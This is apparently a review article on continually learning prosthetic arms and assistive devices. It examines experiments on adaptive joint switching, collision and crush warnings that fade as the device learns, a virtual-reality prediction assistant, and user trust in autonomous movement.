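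The arm learned to switch to the gripper when it came to rest in line with a ball, but people also stop there to make small adjustments. Undoing a wrong switch could take four more signals. Sometimes the arm switched just as the user started moving again, so the user moved the wrong joint. The arm recorded this movement as approval and became more likely to repeat the error. This is the kind of maladaptation the authors warned about, and it occurred in a short laboratory task. Edwards suggested adding a brief delay after each autonomous switch, during which movement would not count as approval, or a camera to help the arm tell similar situations apart.

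### Moving joints together and learning from reward

Sherstan, Modayil and Pilarski (2015), in *Direct Predictive Collaborative Control of a Prosthetic Arm*, let the device share control of the movement itself. The user still moves one joint at a time, while the system learns during use to predict the angles the joints will reach and uses these predictions to help move the arm. Pilarski and colleagues compared this to two people carrying a sofa, where one sees the other start to turn and swings their own end round. They called the system a limited form of communicative capital and gave no performance figures. Errors probably matter more here than in adaptive switching, where a wrong suggestion means the user must send another signal but doesn't move the arm.

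None of these devices had a goal, so the authors also drew on two studies of systems trained by reward. In the first, from 2011, Pilarski and his co-workers had a reinforcement learning system control several joints of a robotic arm at once. The system received either a predefined reward or a person's approval and disapproval, and its control gradually improved with training. Such a system can use much the same update as the collision predictor, with reward in place of motor load. A positive error means things went better than expected, so the system becomes more likely to repeat what it just did.

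Mathewson and Pilarski followed this up in 2016 by having people control a myoelectric robot arm and give it feedback at the same time. According to Pilarski and colleagues, human feedback could improve what the user and arm achieved together, but the user might have to think harder. The extra effort isn't surprising, since the user has to steer the arm, judge how it is doing and send approval at the right moment. The 2017 paper gives no figures for the gain or the added effort, so readers can't tell whether the gain is worth it. That matters a good deal for the paper's recommendation of goal-seeking prostheses, because a wearer who is busy controlling the arm may have little attention left for training it.

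## How has the idea been tested and used since 2017?

The Edmonton group's later experiments mostly concern signals from the device to the user. They begin with the problem that an arm which keeps learning tends to unlearn any warning that works. Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2019) had avoided this problem in *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* by freezing the arm's collision predictions.

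### Why a successful warning fades

Suppose the arm sounds a warning whenever its prediction of a collision passes 400, and the prediction at a position near the wall is 500. The user hears the warning and turns back, so the arm touches nothing and moves to a position where the prediction is only 100. With a discount of 0.9, the better estimate for the earlier position is 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is 410 below the old prediction. A step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of that gap and leaves 459. A second successful warning lowers the prediction to 422 and a third lowers it to 389, so on the fourth approach the arm gives no warning there. (The predictions are illustrative, but the threshold, discount and step size come from the experiment below.)

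The user may not hit the wall straight away. The arm first moves a little farther, into a range of positions where the old prediction is still high, and the warning sounds there instead. Then that prediction fades too. The arm gets closer to the wall each time before turning back, until it hits the wall. The collision restores the warnings, and the cycle starts again.

Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023), in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, looked for a way to break this cycle. In "Pavlovian signalling", the device learns the prediction, but its response to a high prediction, such as a tone, stays fixed. They replaced the Bento Arm's hand with a rod covered in conductive tape and lined a wooden frame with the same tape, so the software could register every touch. In most of the tests, a program moved the arm sideways until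 it touched the frame or a warning came, then backed it off and sent it the other way. Each trial consisted of 50 back-and-forth movements and began with nothing learned.

With the version closest to the 2019 method, the arm kept hitting the frame throughout the trials. Parker and colleagues first added an eligibility trace, a fading record of the positions the arm has just passed through. When the arm hits a wall, the software updates all of those positions, not just the last one. With the trace, the software learned sooner where the walls were and the arm hit them much less often, but the software still forgot what it had learned.

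The arm hit the walls more often with off-policy learning than with the trace and ordinary learning, although the group had expected off-policy learning to solve the problem. An off-policy learner makes predictions about one way of behaving using data from another. Here the prediction for rightward movement changed only while the arm was moving right, so turning back to the left should not have counted as evidence that the right-hand wall had gone. Parker and colleagues think off-policy learning did worse partly because each of the two predictors learned from only part of the movement. They tested a single off-policy algorithm, with a larger step size than the other methods, so the result does not rule out off-policy learning in general.

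The remedy that worked best changed which prediction triggers the warning. The arm still learns about its current position, but the warning depends on the prediction for a range of positions farther ahead. If the warning works, the arm never enters that range, so the prediction there should not fade. When the warning used the prediction two ranges ahead, the arm touched each wall once and never again. Using the prediction one range ahead still led to occasional collisions, which the researchers attributed to physical causes such as play in the motors and the arm's momentum.

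The test had only one participant, who steered the arm with a thumbstick while facing away from it and did three trials with each method. The trace alone led to repeated collisions. Looking two ranges ahead reduced them, and looking four ranges ahead left only one. The arm kept moving past the point where the warning came because a person takes time to react and the warning sound was slightly late.

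Parker and colleagues argue that one participant is enough to count against a method, because a device meant to adapt to each individual has failed if it fails for one of them. This is a fair argument against the methods that failed, but it doesn't show that four ranges would suit anyone else. The researchers also picked that number by hand. They suggested that the arm could instead learn to predict where it was heading, as in Sherstan's shared-control system, and warn the user when it predicted contact there.

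A device should sometimes discard what it has learned, though. If someone moves the wall back, warnings about its old position become a nuisance. An arm that predicts collisions can detect the change only if the user ignores the warning and keeps going.

### A learning assistant in virtual reality

This kind of forgetting doesn't arise when the event happens regardless of what the user does. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) used such an event, a cold wind in a virtual landscape called the Frost Hollow. Most of the team, which included Parker and Pilarski, worked at DeepMind. The participant stood in a small warm circle for about 27 seconds in total to fill a heat gauge, then raised a controller to score a point. The wind blew for four seconds roughly every 20 seconds, and a fifth of a second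 in it emptied the gauge.

A machine assistant learned to predict the wind and vibrated the participant's other controller when the prediction passed a threshold. It began each five-minute trial with no prior learning. One version divided the time since the last gust into equal half-second steps. A second version used steps that grew longer as time passed, which made it less precise around the next gust but quicker to learn. When the gusts came at regular intervals, the second version gave useful warnings after two gusts, while the first needed six or seven.

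The pandemic kept the team from recruiting outside participants, so a team member did all 90 trials. This person knew how the assistants worked but not which one was active. Neither assistant significantly increased the number of points. With a regular wind, the participant spent less time in the wind with either assistant than without one. With a random wind, only the quick learner reduced that time, but it also reduced the time spent in the warm circle. The losses from this extra caution seem to have roughly equaled the gains.

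The participant's notes suggest a benefit that the score didn't capture: "With trust in my agent, I can let [my] mind wander". A prosthesis that let its wearer look away from the hand would be valuable even if tasks took just as long. The participant usually waited for the quick learner's warning before moving, but often left the circle before the precise learner's warning came. The participant gambled on scoring a point between the warning and the wind 14 times, 13 of them with the quick learner. That may reflect trust, or the quick learner's earlier warnings may simply have left more time to gamble.

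Brenneis and colleagues suggested that fast learning might matter more than accuracy for trust. If they are right, devices that learn from scratch are at a disadvantage, because they perform worst while the user is forming an opinion of them. The team recommended that a larger study include an assistant trained in advance, to separate the effect of ongoing learning from the effect of having any assistant at all. Edwards's adaptive switching experiments also lacked this comparison.

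### Direct and predictive feedback

Parker later studied how people respond when a device's warnings fail at first. Sixteen people without limb difference, all new to muscle control, wore a robot hand on a brace next to their own hand. They carried flexible cups back and forth across a table, and a sound played if they crushed one. In the second round, the hand also gave an earlier warning sound. For eight people, the warning came when the load on the hand's motor passed a threshold (direct feedback). For the other eight, it came when a learned prediction of that load passed the same threshold (predictive feedback). This prediction had to be learned during use, so the first few crushes came without a warning.

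Participants had to crush the cup on purpose in about one movement in five. This probably limited the software's forgetting, because it kept receiving new examples of a crush no matter how careful participants were the rest of the time.

Direct feedback worked better than feedback based on prediction. People who had it were faster in every phase of the movement, and the number of cups they crushed fell much more between the two rounds. Parker had expected the two kinds of feedback to be almost equally effective, because the earlier warnings from prediction would make up for the ones it missed at the start. One participant with direct feedback crushed cups deliberately to find out how the warning worked, which added to that group's total.

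The main result in favour of prediction was that the predictive group spent a smaller share of each movement grasping and releasing the cup. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less time. For example, someone who grasps for 2.4 seconds of a 12-second movement (20 percent) spends a smaller share grasping than someone who takes 2 seconds of an 8-second movement (25 percent), but is still slower to grasp. The predictive group also tended to look at the cup earlier before picking it up, which can be a sign of confidence. Parker doubted that the warnings explained the earlier looking, since they made no difference until the hand had closed on the cup.

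The interviews were more favourable. People with predictive feedback noticed that the early warnings were missing. Parker had expected this to make them suspicious, but most got past it and later said the warnings had become more consistent. One person was first confused by the feedback, then found it overbearing, and was more positive once the interviewer explained that it had been adapting. Parker acknowledges that the questions were somewhat leading. The novelty of a device that improves might also wear off, and the device would need to prevent crushes at least as well as direct feedback does to keep a user's interest for long.

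Users were not very good at telling whether the device was learning. Most participants thought they had the predictive version, including people with direct feedback, who took its apparent inconsistency as a sign of machine learning. Under the 2017 scheme, that mistaken belief would count towards their agency. One participant said no warning had come without a crush, although the software recorded 13 warnings and only 6 crushes. Researchers therefore can't rely on interviews alone to measure what a user has learned about a device.

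The way participants responded to the warnings is better evidence of communicative capital. They tried to stop squeezing just before the sound instead of waiting to hear it, which suggests that they had learned roughly where it would come. But people in both groups said they learned about the hand and the task from the feedback. A signal with a fixed threshold can evidently help a user build such knowledge, and in this study it also prevented more crushes. The thesis lists the work as in preparation for *Nature Human Behaviour*, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

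### Joint action and incremental learning

The work that builds most directly on communicative capital has come from the same university. Mathewson and colleagues published the journal version in a special issue on human-aligned reinforcement learning, which brought it to readers outside rehabilitation. Dawson and colleagues, who included Parker and Pilarski, cited both versions and extended the idea by treating user and device as partners in joint action. They posted their paper in 2022 and presented it at a robotics conference in Heidelberg in September 2024.

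Their framework borrows four features from research on people who act together:

- **Representation:** each partner has some internal model of its own task and the shared goal.
- **Monitoring:** each partner keeps track of its own actions, the other's actions and how well its task is going.
- **Prediction:** each partner predicts what it or the other will do.
- **Coordination smoothing:** the partners do other things that make it easier to work together.

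Adaptive switching keeps the joints in the same order while the user is choosing one, which is a form of smoothing. Users do something similar when they make their muscle signals more distinct. A fixed controller predicts nothing, while pattern recognition and adaptive switching predict what the user intends but not their own actions.

Designers can use this list without measuring agency or adding it up, which makes it more practical than the 2017 scheme. Dawson and colleagues used it to recommend that devices tell users more about the state of the controller, and that users tell a pattern-recognition system whether it guessed correctly. The second suggestion resembles training by approval, except that the user's feedback would correct a classifier rather than give the device a goal. The framework remains conceptual, since the seven authors agreed on the ratings among themselves and ran no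 experiment to test whether controllers with more of these features work better.

A larger body of research deals with learning during use without treating the prosthesis as an agent. In *(Un)supervised (Co)adaptation via Incremental Learning for Myoelectric Control* (2025), Campbell, Egle and 12 colleagues, including Pilarski, reviewed methods that keep updating the program that turns muscle signals into movements. They sorted the methods into four groups: recalibration on demand, unsupervised learning, learning that depends on the predictor, and learning that depends on the environment.

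Two of the open problems in the review by Campbell and colleagues resemble concerns that Pilarski and colleagues had in 2017. First, when a muscle signal changes, the software has to work out whether the change is noise or a change in the user's behaviour. If it treats a shifted electrode as a new habit, or a new habit as noise, it will adapt in the wrong way. Second, designers have to decide how much the user should adapt and how much the model should. Campbell and colleagues reached the problem of a user and a model adapting to each other through the engineering of muscle signals, so readers can take it seriously without accepting the 2017 theory of agency.

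The evidence in this area often comes from people with intact arms. *Optimization of myoelectric control via context-informed incremental learning*, a thesis from the University of New Brunswick, extends one of the environment-dependent methods to several kinds of model and to proportional control. All its participants were able-bodied, and it leaves clinical use and measurements of the user's sense of agency to future work.

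Di Domenico, Egle and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Adaptive Velocity and Position Control of 3-DoFs Prosthesis via Incremental Learning*, compared two ways of turning muscle signals into movement. In velocity control the signal sets how fast a joint moves, and in position control it sets where the joint goes. The software kept learning under both. Five people with limb difference and six able-bodied people used each method for four sessions to control a prosthesis with three powered joints, which could move at the same time. Four of the eight authors had also worked on the review with Pilarski, but the study is best seen as parallel to the 2017 proposal because it doesn't test whether a device should have goals.

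Velocity control gave lower errors, more successes, more direct paths and a lower workload in both groups of participants. Participants did not rate position control as more usable, although it led them to move more joints at once, which might seem more natural. Able-bodied participants improved over time with both methods, while those with limb difference improved significantly only with position control. The four sessions gave the user and software more time to adapt to each other than Edwards's three-minute trials did. However, Di Domenico and colleagues compared two learning systems, so the improvement could come from the software's learning, the user's practice or both.

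### Movements the user did not command

A goal-seeking prosthesis might sometimes move when its user has given no command. The Edmonton experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether users would accept this, because an autonomous switch only determines which joint the next command will move, and the arm stays still until the user acts. Pilarski and colleagues reported that people using autonomous switching began to anticipate the arm's switches, and often started to move the next joint before they heard the sound that announced the switch. Users also seemed to monitor the arm less where its predictions were nearly always right.

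The 2017 paper also describes a walking-aid robot that learns how to share control with its user and takes over the speed in some situations to keep that person safe. Someone about to fall may well welcome this, but it is harder to say whether a prosthesis user would welcome a hand that opened because it had correctly predicted that they were about to put down a cup.

Parker's interviews suggest that people judge unwanted movements more harshly than bad information. Participants tended to blame the hand when they had trouble controlling it, but not when a warning failed to come. One participant was trying to put a cup down when the hand closed and crushed it, and described telling the hand to "let go", as if it were acting on its own. The hand had no goals and was probably responding to a muscle signal that the participant didn't mean to send, but a misread signal and an autonomous decision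 may look the same to users. They could therefore blame a device that moves autonomously for ordinary control errors as well as for its own mistakes.
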